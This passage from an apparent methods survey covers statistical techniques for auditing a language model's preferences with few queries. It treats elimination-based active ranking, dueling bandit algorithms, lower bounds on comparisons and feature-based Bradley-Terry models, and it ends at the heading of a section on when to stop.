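The algorithm of Heckel and colleagues doesn't use transitivity. To find the top k items, it works in rounds:

1. Compare each item still in play with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items. The item's share of wins estimates its Borda score.
2. After t rounds, calculate the margin α = √( ln(125n ln(1.12t)/δ) / t ).
3. Put an item in the top group if its share of wins exceeds that of the item in place k + 1 by more than 4α. Put it in the bottom group if its share falls short of that of the item in place k by more than 4α. Either way, the item leaves play, though it can still serve as an opponent.
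4. Adjust k for the items already placed, and stop when none are left.

The same method can find a full order by using a boundary between each pair of adjacent places. Each comparison counts only towards the score of the item whose turn it is, even though the answer also contains information about the opponent.

A fixed random design gives every item the same number of comparisons. To find the top k reliably by counting wins, it needs a total proportional to

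n ln n / (Bₖ − Bₖ₊₁)²,

where Bₖ is the k-th highest Borda score. Every item thus gets as many comparisons as the two at the boundary require. Elimination replaces n/(Bₖ − Bₖ₊₁)² with a sum in which each item contributes one over its own squared distance from the boundary, again up to logarithmic factors.

If neighbouring Borda scores are about 1/n apart, the fixed design needs on the order of n³ comparisons. With elimination, an item j places from the boundary adds n²/j² comparisons. The sum of 1/j² on each side of the boundary stays below 1.65 for a list of any length, so the total is on the order of n², potentially a factor of n fewer than the fixed design needs.

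Elimination saves no queries if the top k items all have one score and the remaining items all have another, because every item is then equally far from the boundary and none can be dropped early. It also saves few queries when finding the full order of items with evenly spaced scores, because every item has a close neighbour.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, finding the exact top ten in the running example takes about 390,000 comparisons by elimination and 24 million with a fixed random design. For the full order, the figures are 15 million and 32 million, only about a factor of two apart.

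The published margins are also very cautious. With 200 items and δ = 0.05, even the lowest-ranked item would typically take about 430 rounds to eliminate, or 86,000 comparisons. Heckel and colleagues used much narrower margins in their simulations. Those would eliminate the lowest-ranked item after about 19 rounds, or 3,800 comparisons, but their proof doesn't cover the narrower margins.

### Why a Bradley-Terry model hardly helps

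Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming the answers follow a Bradley-Terry model can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that all preference probabilities stay some distance from 0 and 1. With or without the model, separating two items with similar scores takes a number of calls proportional to one over the squared gap between them. The model helps an algorithm choose closely matched pairs, but if all probabilities lie between 0.25 and 0.75, a call about the most lopsided pair still provides three quarters as much information as a call about a tie.

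The proof is less informative about near-certain preferences. In the extreme case where the better item always wins, sorting finds the top item in about n log n comparisons, while elimination needs about n² log n. Language models often come close to this extreme, as GPT-5.1 did for most pairs in Autenrieth's audit of tutoring scenarios.

Sorting can also need fewer comparisons than elimination when preferences are weak. Suppose the better item wins 60% of comparisons, however far apart the two items are. Ren and colleagues point out that neighbouring Borda scores then differ very little (by about 0.001 for 200 items). Elimination therefore needs on the order of n³ log n comparisons to find the full order, while insertion by noisy binary search needs on the order of n log n.

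Elimination is more robust when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the model's probabilities with random numbers. Elimination still found the item with the highest Borda score at the guaranteed error rate. Two algorithms that rely on an underlying order, one of them based on sorting, needed many more comparisons and failed much more often.

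### Accepting an approximate order

Most of the calls needed for an exact ranking go to pairs whose order hardly matters. Falahatgar and colleagues therefore aim for an ε-ranking, in which an item may rank above a better one only if the better one is preferred with probability at most ½ + ε. With ε = 0.05 in the running example, only items up to six places apart can end up in the wrong order. These 1,179 pairs are 5.9% of the total, so Kendall's tau is at least 0.88. The cap on calls for a single comparison falls from about 32,500 to 738.

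Falahatgar and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs on the order of n log n/ε² comparisons, and their own algorithm comes within a factor of (log log n)³ of that bound. Their algorithm ranks a small random sample of items to use as anchors, places every other item between two anchors by noisy binary search, and then sorts the items within each gap. The guarantee requires strong stochastic transitivity and a limit on how fast preferences strengthen with distance. Both conditions hold under the Bradley-Terry model. Without any such conditions, ranking takes on the order of n² comparisons.

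The algorithm is impractical for an audit of this size. With 200 items and ε = 0.05, the published settings produce a single anchor and require almost five million calls to check one item against it. The result is a useful guide to how the number of calls grows, but an auditor would do better to sort repeatedly and fit scores.

Elimination can also allow up to h wrong items in the top k of n items, as in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. The algorithm looks for k − h items that clearly belong above n − k − h others, then fills the remaining h places from the items in between without ranking them. When scores are roughly evenly spaced, this divides the number of comparisons by about h. A simulation based on a survey about New York City's environment confirmed this reduction for finding the top 35 of 263 proposals.

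In the running example, accepting two wrong items in the top ten reduces the comparisons needed from about 390,000 to 60,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors could push the total above the 199,000 calls of the exhaustive audit, so the relative saving is more reliable than the absolute number.

### A test in which active ranking saved nothing

Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, tried active ranking, Heckel and colleagues' algorithm, on a real language model. GPT-5-nano compared pairs of features from a dataset, such as the humidity and light level in an office, and chose the one that would be more interesting to base a prediction on. Sato used two datasets, one with five features and one with seven. He estimated the features' Borda scores from 4,096 comparisons, then checked how closely active ranking and random counting reproduced those scores with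 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 comparisons.

Active ranking and plain counting were almost equally accurate at every query budget. Sato called active ranking "overly conservative" because it left many pairs unresolved, and chose plain counting, which allows all queries to be sent in parallel.

The published margins are enough to explain the result. Two items' shares of wins can differ by at most 1, so the active algorithm can't eliminate any item until 4α falls below 1. With five items and δ = 0.05, that takes 178 rounds, or 890 comparisons, and with seven items it takes almost 1,300 comparisons. If Sato used these margins, the algorithm could not have eliminated anything within 256 comparisons. Until it eliminates an item, it compares every item with random opponents, just as plain counting does.

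The test would have favoured plain counting even with narrower margins. Sato measured the average error of all the Borda scores, but elimination saves queries by leaving the scores of clearly placed items imprecise. Five items also form only ten pairs, so 256 comparisons cover each pair about 25 times, and there is little to gain from choosing which pairs to compare.

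## Dueling bandits and the search for the most and least preferred items

An auditor who only wants to identify the language model's favourite item, or the ten it likes least, can use a dueling bandit algorithm. In each round, the algorithm chooses two items, sees only which one wins, and uses all the results so far to choose the next pair. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the dueling version, the gambler pulls two levers at once and learns only which machine did better. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys dozens of algorithms for this problem. Most assume that the answers are independent, so the auditor should vary the prompt between calls.

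### Three meanings of "most preferred"

The survey literature uses three definitions of the best item:

- The **Condorcet winner** beats every other item, meaning that the model picks it in more than half of the calls against each of them.
- The **Copeland winner** beats the largest number of other items. Several items can tie for this.
- The **Borda winner** has the highest Borda score.

In the table below, each entry is the probability that the model picks the item in the row over the item in the column.

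| | A | B | C | D | E | Items beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | 1 | 0.39 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 2 | 0.48 |

A is the Copeland winner and B is the Borda winner. There is no Condorcet winner, because A loses to E. Without E, A would be the Condorcet winner, but B would still have the highest Borda score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all three winners are the same item.

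*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) looks for the Condorcet winner because people offered a choice between it and the Borda winner would usually take it. A Condorcet winner also remains the winner if the auditor removes other items, while B loses its Borda lead if C and D are dropped. Zoghi and colleagues used simulated clicks to compare 64 methods of ranking search results, and found that random subsets of every size had a Condorcet winner with a probability above 0.97, even though cycles often ruled out a complete order.

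### Regret and identification

Much of the research on dueling bandits deals with services that learn from their users, such as search engines. Every comparison shows a user results from two ranking methods, so comparing two poor methods has a cost. If item 1 is the Condorcet winner and Δ₁ᵢ = p₁ᵢ − ½ is its lead over item i, the regret from comparing items i and j is

r = (Δ₁ᵢ + Δ₁ⱼ) / 2.

In the audit of 200 items, with scores spread evenly over six Bradley-Terry units, comparing the two lowest-ranked items has a regret of about 0.50, while comparing the two highest-ranked items has a regret of only 0.004. But the auditor pays for one call either way, and comparing two unpopular items harms no user.

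An audit therefore usually calls for identification, which means finding the right answer with few comparisons and a stated chance of error, δ. The Stanford textbook chapter *Action* similarly distinguishes measurement, which aims to reduce uncertainty, from reward maximisation, which aims for good decisions despite uncertainty.

Regret is zero only when the algorithm compares the favourite with itself, so a good regret-minimising algorithm does this more and more often. These comparisons can reveal position bias but not preferences. An auditor who uses such an algorithm should therefore forbid self-comparisons and add a stopping rule.

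### Choosing pairs by upper confidence bounds

Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, RUCB, gives every item the benefit of the doubt until the evidence against it is strong. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times item i has beaten item j, nᵢⱼ the number of times the algorithm has compared them, and t the current round. The upper confidence bound on i's chance of beating j is

uᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / nᵢⱼ + √( α ln t / nᵢⱼ ).

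Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the upper bounds for all pairs. A pair without any comparisons gets a bound above one half in both directions.
2. Form a pool of the items whose upper bounds are at least one half against every opponent, and draw a champion from it at random. If the pool is empty, draw from all the items.
3. Choose as challenger the item with the highest upper bound on its chance of beating the champion. The champion's bound against itself is one half, so it faces itself only if no other item has a higher bound.
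4. Ask the language model to choose between the two, and record the winner.

When the auditor stops, RUCB returns the item that has beaten the most others. A larger value of the constant α keeps items in the pool longer. At round 10,000, an item that has lost every comparison with one opponent leaves the pool after 19 losses if α = 0.51 and after 74 if α = 2.

The proof bounds regret by an initial period plus an amount that grows with ln t. In this bound, the initial period for 200 items and δ = 0.05 is about 120 rounds at α = 2 and 10³⁸¹ rounds at α = 0.51. Zoghi and colleagues used α = 0.51 in their experiments, so the guarantee is of no practical use there.

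In those experiments, which used 16, 32 and 64 ranking methods, RUCB still reached higher accuracy than an earlier algorithm, Condorcet SAVAGE, in about a fifth of the time. SAVAGE compares random pairs and drops an item once another has clearly beaten it, so the result suggests that choosing which pairs to compare can save much more time than elimination alone.

The 2013 proof gives a regret bound on the order of K² log T for K items and T rounds. Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite a later bound of K² + K log T. With 200 items, K² is 40,000, about twice the number of pairs, so even the better bound doesn't guarantee fewer queries than asking about every pair once.

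### Choosing pairs by posterior sampling

Double Thompson Sampling replaces most of this optimism with random draws. For each pair, it keeps a posterior distribution over the preference probability, Beta(wᵢⱼ + 1, wⱼᵢ + 1). If item i has won three of four comparisons with j, 81% of draws from this distribution favor i. After 30 wins in 40 comparisons, more than 99.9% do. The algorithm therefore keeps testing uncertain pairs and tests settled ones less and less often.

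Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, give these steps for each round:

1. Use RUCB's upper bounds to count how many opponents each item might beat, and keep only the items with the highest count.
2. Draw a preference probability for every pair. Of the items kept, choose the one that beats the most opponents in this draw.
3. Draw new probabilities for that item's pairs. Choose the opponent with the highest drawn probability of beating it, but skip opponents that are already almost certain to beat it.
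4. Ask about the two items and update the counts.

Step 1 prevents the algorithm from getting stuck on the wrong item. Wu and Liu give an example in which the Condorcet winner beats every other item with probability 0.501, while a second item loses narrowly to the winner but always beats the rest. Random draws alone would usually favour the second item. An auditor might well find that item more interesting, and Wu and Liu note that the Borda winner may be a better target here.

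For K items and T comparisons, the regret bound is on the order of K² log T in general and K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner. With 200 items, the K² log log T term in the second bound is larger than the K log T term at any realistic number of calls, ignoring constants. RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling both treat the 19,900 pairs as unrelated. Replacing the separate Beta distributions with a posterior over Bradley-Terry scores would let each answer inform many pairs.

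### The fewest comparisons that can identify a favourite

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, work out how much evidence it takes to rule out an item. It depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pair's answers and a coin toss,

d(p, ½) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

Ruling out item i by comparing it only with a better item j takes about ln T / d(pᵢⱼ, ½) comparisons in the long run. Multiplying this by the regret per comparison, and choosing the cheapest opponent for each item, gives the lower bound on total regret:

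ln T × Σᵢ minⱼ (Δ₁ᵢ + Δ₁ⱼ) / (2 d(pᵢⱼ, ½)).

Here i runs over all items except the favourite, and j over the items that beat i. Komiyama and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this bound for large T.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, derive the counterpart for identification. If every comparison costs the same, an algorithm that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists needs on average at least

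ln(1/(4δ)) × Σᵢ 1 / maxⱼ d(pᵢⱼ, ½)

comparisons. The best plan compares each losing item only with the opponent that beats it most clearly, so K items need only K − 1 pairs. In one of their examples, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.63 and item 3 with probability 0.65, while item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.60. The best plan spends 57% of its comparisons on items 1 and 2 and 43% on items 1 and 3. It never asks about items 2 and 3.

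### What the search leaves behind

In the running example, the favourite beats each other item more clearly than any other item does, so the best plan is to compare every other item only with the favourite. At 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 23,600 comparisons, most of them between the favourite and the items closest to it in preference.

| Place of the item compared with the favourite | Comparisons | Comparisons per item |
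|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,170 | 14,170 |
| 3 to 10 | 7,660 | 960 |
| 11 to 100 | 1,500 | 17 |
| 101 to 200 | 260 | 2.6 |

This is efficient for identifying the favourite, but the lower half of the list gets only 1% of the comparisons. Each of those 100 items is compared with the favourite two or three times and will probably lose every time, so the data can hardly distinguish the item in place 110 from the item in place 190. If the order within the lower half is close to random, that alone puts about 2,500 pairs in the wrong order, or 12% of all pairs. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of random comparisons would misorder only about 3.4% of pairs. But it could not reliably identify the favourite, because the standard error of a score gap would be about 0.26, which is equivalent to more than eight places in the ranking.

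Exchange rates would also be less accurate. The item ranked 50th gets about eight comparisons, which leaves a standard error of roughly 0.9 on its gap to the favourite. With the slope of 0.73 from Zhou and Ackerman's utilities for saving Christians, an error of that size changes an exchange rate by a factor of more than three.

A real algorithm needs more comparisons than this because it has to find the favourite. Gharat and colleagues' algorithm approaches the lower bound as δ shrinks towards zero, but it gives priority to any pair with fewer than √t comparisons by round t. With 19,900 pairs, it would therefore cycle through all of them until about round 396 million. This makes it much better suited to comparing a dozen items than to auditing 200.

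The auditor can save most of the comparisons by accepting an item ranked close to the favourite. Ruling out the second-placed item alone accounts for 60% of the lower bound. By the same formula, ruling out only the items seven or more places below the favourite would take about 2,450 comparisons.

### Finding the top ten and the bottom ten

A preference audit is usually more informative if it names several items at each end of the list. Heckel and colleagues' formula for elimination by Borda score shows that this requires few additional comparisons. The table assumes evenly spaced Borda scores and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

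| What the auditor wants from 200 items | Relative number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| The favourite | 2.6 |
| The top ten, in any order | 3.2 |
| The top ten and the bottom ten, each in any order | 6.4 |
| The full order | 200 |

Finding the top ten takes only about a fifth more comparisons than finding the favourite. For the bottom ten, the auditor can run the same algorithm with winners and losers swapped in the records. The prompt should stay the same, because asking which item the model likes less may elicit different preferences.

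Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a method by Mohajer and colleagues that finds the top k items through knockout tournaments. It assumes that the items have a consistent order. For the top ten of 200 items, it works as follows:

1. Divide the items into ten groups of 20 and hold a knockout tournament in each. This takes 190 matches, each with enough calls to make the result reliable.
2. Put the ten group winners on a shortlist and find the best of them.
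3. Move that item to the top ten, and replace it on the shortlist with the next best item from its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the top ten is full.

For K items, the number of comparisons is on the order of (K + k log k) × max(log k, log log K), divided by the square of the smallest lead the algorithm has to detect. If only membership of the top k matters, this lead is that of item k over item k + 1. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) characterises the sampling plan that needs the fewest comparisons when the permitted chance of error is very small.

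An auditor can also adapt posterior sampling. In each round, a program draws a score for every item from the Bradley-Terry posterior, sorts the items, and has the model compare those ranked 10th and 11th. The same draw supplies a pair for the bottom boundary, the items ranked 190th and 191st. As the posterior narrows, the calls concentrate on items that might belong on either side of a boundary. Nobody has shown how many calls this design saves in a preference audit.

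### Savings measured with language models

Three recent studies apply dueling bandits to language models, though not to the countries, policies or tasks that preference audits usually cover. Of these, only *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compares dueling bandits with choosing pairs at random. It searches for the best of 50 prompts for answering questions. Llama 3.3 70B compared the answers that two prompts produced, so the preferences were a model's, but they were about the quality of answers.

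Each round had 50 comparisons. The table shows the leading prompt's scores, from 1 to 5, on four types of question. A language model assigned these scores by comparing the answers with reference answers.

| Type of question | Random pairs, 15 rounds | RUCB, 15 rounds | Double Thompson Sampling, 5 rounds | Double Thompson Sampling, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.52 | 4.61 |
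| Entity | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.38 | 4.48 |
| Numeric | 4.00 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| Location | 4.33 | 4.39 | 4.32 | 4.45 |

On three of the four question types, Double Thompson Sampling did about as well after 5 rounds as random pairs did after 15. On entity questions, it needed 10 rounds to do so. RUCB did worse than random pairs on entity questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that when rounds are limited, algorithms like RUCB use too many of them to resolve near-ties.

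These scores measure how good the chosen prompt was, not whether the algorithm found the judge's favourite. On geometry problems where two prompts led to different answers, Llama preferred the correct answer only 59% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Such errors are a problem for someone choosing a prompt, but an auditor would want to measure them because they are part of what the model prefers.

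*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 models choose between their own solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The program fits a Bradley-Terry posterior, draws scores from it and pairs the solutions that rank highest in the draw. It stops comparing a solution once the upper bound on its score falls below the highest lower bound of any solution. The best solutions also serve as examples for new ones. With this method, Gemma 3 4B solved 94% of the mathematics problems, over 20 percentage points more than with any other method tested. But the experiments don't separate the effect of the pairing rule from that of the new solutions, so they provide no estimate of the queries saved.

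Duel-Evolve compares each pair in both orders and discards the pair if the two answers disagree, which would be harmful in an audit. If the answers are independent and there is no position bias, an item that wins 60% of calls wins 69% of the remaining pairs, and every gap between Bradley-Terry scores doubles. This doesn't change which item is the favourite, but it would make exchange rates badly wrong.

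Gharat and colleagues studied people's preferences among language models, using votes from the website Chatbot Arena. They simulated new votes from the recorded preference probabilities for four tasks, including image generation and web search, and allowed a one in ten billion chance of error. Each task had a Condorcet winner, even though the preferences on the vision task contained a cycle. Two simpler methods cost 3.4 to 9 times as much as their algorithm in the cases where those methods finished within ten times its cost. Accounting for differences in what the models cost to run reduced the algorithm's cost by only 2.4% to 5.9%. This would help even less in a preference audit, where calls usually cost about the same.

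## Using features shared by items to need fewer comparisons

RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling treat every pair as a separate unknown, and even a Bradley-Terry model needs a separate score for every item. But the items in an audit often share features, such as a religion, an age or a topic. If those features explain the language model's choices, the auditor can use each answer to learn about other items with the same features, including items that nobody has compared. The auditor then needs fewer comparisons because there are fewer unknowns to estimate, even if the pairs are picked at random.

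### Items placed on a map

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats each item as a point in d-dimensional space. Items closer to a reference point rank higher. In a preference audit, the reference point would be the language model's ideal item. The auditor knows the positions of the items but not of the reference point.

Suppose 200 items lie at known positions along a line, and the model prefers items closer to some reference point on it. Each choice between two items shows which side of their midpoint the reference point is on. The 19,900 midpoints divide the line into 19,901 stretches, each with its own ranking, and 15 well-chosen comparisons are enough to find the stretch that contains the reference point. If the positions are unknown, sorting the items takes at least 1,246 comparisons.

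The number of possible rankings of n items in d dimensions grows roughly as n²ᵈ. For 200 items, finding the ranking takes at least 28 answers in two dimensions, 65 in five and 121 in ten. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds the items to the ranking one at a time, in random order, and skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones. On average, it needs on the order of d log n comparisons.

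This result requires an accurate map and consistent answers. It is an average over all the rankings the map allows, so some rankings take more comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak also give an error-tolerant version for answers that are only probably correct. In a test with audio signals, this version needed only 14.5% to 18.5% of the pairs, but 21% to 23% of the human answers conflicted with the map, and more questions could not have corrected those errors.

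Jamieson and Nowak also prove that finding the exact ranking from random pairs takes almost all the comparisons. On the line, for example, the auditor needs the two pairs whose midpoints are closest to the reference point, one on each side, and random selection would take two thirds of the pairs, on average, to include both. An approximate ranking takes far fewer comparisons. After 200 random pairs, the order of only about 1% of the pairs would still be unknown.

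### Weights for features instead of scores for items

A more common approach describes each item i by a list of d numbers, xᵢ, and gives each number a weight. The item's score is the weighted sum θ·xᵢ, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−θ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)).

The auditor now estimates d weights instead of 199 free scores. If v is the variance of the estimated gap between two items, the average of p(1 − p)·v over all calls equals the number of free parameters divided by the number of calls. With random pairs, the number of calls needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to the number of parameters, so estimating 20 feature weights would take about a tenth as many calls as estimating 199 scores.

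*On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for n items with d features, on the order of d·n·log³n/ε² random comparisons are enough to estimate the feature weights, up to a common scale, with error ε. Unlike earlier proofs, its proof accounts for the dependence between comparisons that share an item. For 20 features and 200 items, the bound is about 600,000 comparisons even at ε = 1, ignoring constants, so it is of no practical help here.

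Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample*, combine feature weights with an adaptive rule called GURO. It picks the pair with the largest value of

p(1 − p)·√v,

which approximates the standard error of the predicted preference probability. D-optimality uses v instead of √v, so GURO gives relatively more weight to near-ties. In the earlier example, D-optimality valued a little-tested pair 2 units apart ten times as highly as a well-tested near-tie. GURO values it only twice as highly.

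Bergström and colleagues tested GURO on four tasks. The answers for the X-rays were simulated, and people supplied the rest.

| Question | Items | Features | Recorded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chest X-ray shows the older person? | 200 | 35 | – |
| Which image is more distorted? | 100 | 63 | 27,730 |
| Which political advertisement is more negative? | 935 | 162 | 9,528 |
| Which person looks older? | 6,072 | 75 | 110,349 |

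GURO ordered the X-rays more accurately over 2,000 comparisons than random pairs or expected information gain did. Information gain improved about as fast at first but then levelled off, probably because it avoids pairs with noisy answers, and some of those pairs need several comparisons to get the order right.

For the advertisements and faces, rankings based only on features improved quickly and then leveled off. TrueSkill, a rating system that gives every item its own score, improved more slowly but didn't level off. A hybrid model, which sets an item's score to θ·xᵢ + ζᵢ, did as well as either. Here ζᵢ is a correction for that item, and a penalty keeps the corrections small. The hybrid model also helped when the program chose pairs at random, which confirms that features can reduce the number of comparisons needed even without GURO. Even with useless features, taken from an untrained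 network, the hybrid did about as well as TrueSkill.

Features also allow predictions about items that nobody has compared. After 10,000 comparisons of 3,000 faces, Bergström and colleagues added another 3,072 faces. The features-only model's error barely rose, while the hybrid's rose moderately and TrueSkill's rose sharply. But the new faces came from the same collection as the old ones. When the researchers fitted weights to the younger half of 300 X-rays and used those weights to order the older half, every method did worse on the new images.

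### Items built from attributes

Auditors often create items by combining attributes. For example, ten nationalities, five religions and four ages give 200 descriptions of people. A main-effects model scores each item by adding up the effects of its three attributes. Only differences within an attribute matter, so the model has nine main effects for nationality, four for religion and three for age, or 16 in total. An interaction is a departure from that sum, as when a religion lowers the score for one nationality but not for others.

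| Model | Free parameters | Random calls for equal average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 16 | 3,200 |
| Main effects and two-way interactions | 91 | 18,200 |
| All interactions | 199 | 39,800 |

The model with all interactions is equivalent to giving every item its own score. Using only main effects reduces the number of calls by a factor of 12, but when the scores are spread over six units, choosing pairs well could at most halve the number of calls.

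Survey researchers have long used shared attributes to reduce the number of ratings they need. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares how language models and people rate descriptions built from attributes. The models rated every combination of attributes, but when people do the rating, a well-chosen sample of combinations can be enough to estimate all the effects.

The choice of pairs determines which effects an auditor can see. Nyarko and Schwabe (2018), in *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes*, work this out for attributes with two levels, assuming that all items are about equally preferred. For three attributes, their formulas give these relative amounts of information per call:

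| Attributes that differ within the pair | Each main effect | Each two-way interaction | The three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Pairs that differ in every attribute are best for estimating main effects, but if each attribute has only two levels, they give no information about two-way interactions. With the levels coded +1 and −1, a two-way interaction depends on the product of two codes. Both codes change sign between the two items, so the product is the same for each and the interaction cancels out of the comparison. With more than two levels the cancellation is only partial, but an auditor looking for interactions should still include pairs that share some attributes. If preferences are strong, it also helps to use pairs in which each item has some advantages, because an item that is better in every respect will nearly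 always win.

### Curves for quantities and prices

A quantity can also serve as a feature. Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b separately for each good, such as lives saved in one country, where U(N) is the utility of N units. They use these curves to calculate exchange rates between goods, but don't plot the rates for a good if its curve has a mean squared error above 0.05.

A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in utility. At a slope of 0.73, as in the example of saving Christians, that error is equivalent to changing the quantity by a factor of 1.36. The threshold also doesn't exclude flat curves. If a language model's utilities hardly change with the number of lives, a curve with a slope of 0.1 can fit almost perfectly, but an error of 0.1 in b₁ − b₂ changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.7.

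Zhou and Ackerman check whether fitted utility reliably increases with the number saved, without assuming a logarithmic curve. They calculate the rank correlation between the two for each religion, animal species or country. If the correlation is low, an exchange rate would mean little.

Mazeika and colleagues fit their curves after estimating the utilities, so the curves don't save any queries. An auditor could instead build the curves into the Bradley-Terry model. With 40 countries and five quantities for each, the model has 199 free parameters without curves, 79 if each country has its own curve, and 40 if all the curves share a slope. At 200 calls per parameter, that is 39,800 calls without curves, 15,800 with separate curves, and 8,000 with a shared slope. But a shared slope is a strong assumption, because it forces the exchange rate between two countries to be the same at every quantity.

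Attribute weights can also provide exchange rates directly. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) gives language models 240 dilemmas with two options each, then fits a separate choice model to each language model's answers. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the language model's willingness to pay for that feature. If a view adds 0.6 to an option's score and each extra dollar subtracts 0.02, the view is worth $30. The study runs the language models at temperature 0 and treats unexplained variation between dilemmas as the noise.

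### Embeddings, activations and low-rank models

Many items, such as policies or tasks, don't come with a short list of attributes. An embedding model can supply features by turning each item's text into a list of numbers. Bergström and colleagues did this for the advertisements, then compressed each list to 162 numbers. Estimating 162 feature weights instead of 935 item scores is a large reduction, but the same compression would save little with 200 items. A smaller audit would therefore need stronger compression or a penalty on large weights.

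The language model's own activations, the numbers it computes while reading an item, may be better features. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance. In larger language models, the probes' accuracy approached that of separately fitted utilities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains similar probes on choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks, then tests them on separate tasks from an independent run. Both studies use probes to investigate how language models represent preferences, not to reduce the number of queries. An auditor with access to the activations could use a probe as the feature part of a hybrid model.

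Low-rank models learn the features from the choices themselves. Boroomand and Wright (2025), in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, use one to recommend films. The model gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the user's score for the film. Their program shows the user the pair of films whose comparison should most improve the final recommendation.

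In a preference audit, language models would take the place of users. Twenty models and 200 items have 3,980 free scores, but a low-rank factorization that describes each model and each item with three numbers has only about 650 free parameters. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, which makes it plausible to share information across models in this way. One risk is that predictions for a model with few answers would lean towards what other models prefer.

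For a single language model, a low-rank assumption does not reduce the number of comparisons needed relative to Bradley-Terry, whose table of log-odds already has rank 2. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite an earlier result that on the order of r·n·log n comparisons are enough for preferences of rank r over n items. Estimating ordinary item scores also takes on the order of n log n comparisons.

### When the features miss something

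If the features leave out something that affects the language model's choices, more queries only make the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose a language model treats all 50 combinations of nationality and religion alike, except for one that it places 2 units lower at every age. People in that group win 12% of comparisons with others. A main-effects model fitted to balanced comparisons would put their chance of beating someone of another nationality and religion at 39%. It would also show a false bias against people of the same nationality with other religions, putting their chance at 42% instead of 50%.

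An audit for bias against one group can thus miss most of the bias and attribute some of the rest to the wrong people. If the auditor suspects bias against that group beforehand, adding a parameter for it takes only about 200 more calls at the same average precision. Including all two-way interactions would reveal similar biases against people with any combination of two attributes, but would raise the total to 18,200 calls.

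The hybrid model can correct slowly for differences between items that the features don't capture. Suppose its penalty is set for item corrections with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one item's true score is 2 units below the score its features predict. If that item is compared with items whose scores equal its predicted score, its estimated correction will be about −0.5 after 20 calls and −1.4 after 200. An adaptive rule based only on features may never make those calls, because it can calculate a small variance for an item that has never been compared.

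Overall held-out accuracy is unlikely to reveal the problem, since each of 200 items appears in only 1% of the pairs. Zhou and Ackerman held out 459 to 701 pairs per set of outcomes, or just seven or eight per outcome. A ranking fitted to the same answers is also a poor reference. Bergström and colleagues compared GURO and TrueSkill with a Bradley-Terry ranking of images fitted to the 1,000 comparisons available to both methods. TrueSkill appeared better after about 350 comparisons, but GURO came closer to the reference ranking when it was fitted to all 27,730 comparisons.

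A better check reserves random pairs for every item. In the audit of 200 items, 4,000 reserved calls give each item about 40, since each call involves two items. The auditor fits the feature weights to other calls and calculates for each item

z = (wins − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p)),

where p is the predicted chance of winning each reserved comparison. Flagging items with z above 3.7 or below −3.7 keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 200 items near 5%. An item from the middle of the ranking that is really 2 units lower than predicted would be flagged about four times in five, but an item 1 unit lower would usually escape. Adding up the results for all four ages of a nationality and religion makes a shared difference of 1 unit about as easy to detect as a difference of 2 units in a single item.

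Together with the 3,200 calls for the main effects, this makes 7,200 calls, less than a fifth of the 39,800 needed to score each item separately at the same average precision. The auditor can then give each flagged item or group its own parameter and devote more calls to it.

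## Deciding when to stop asking

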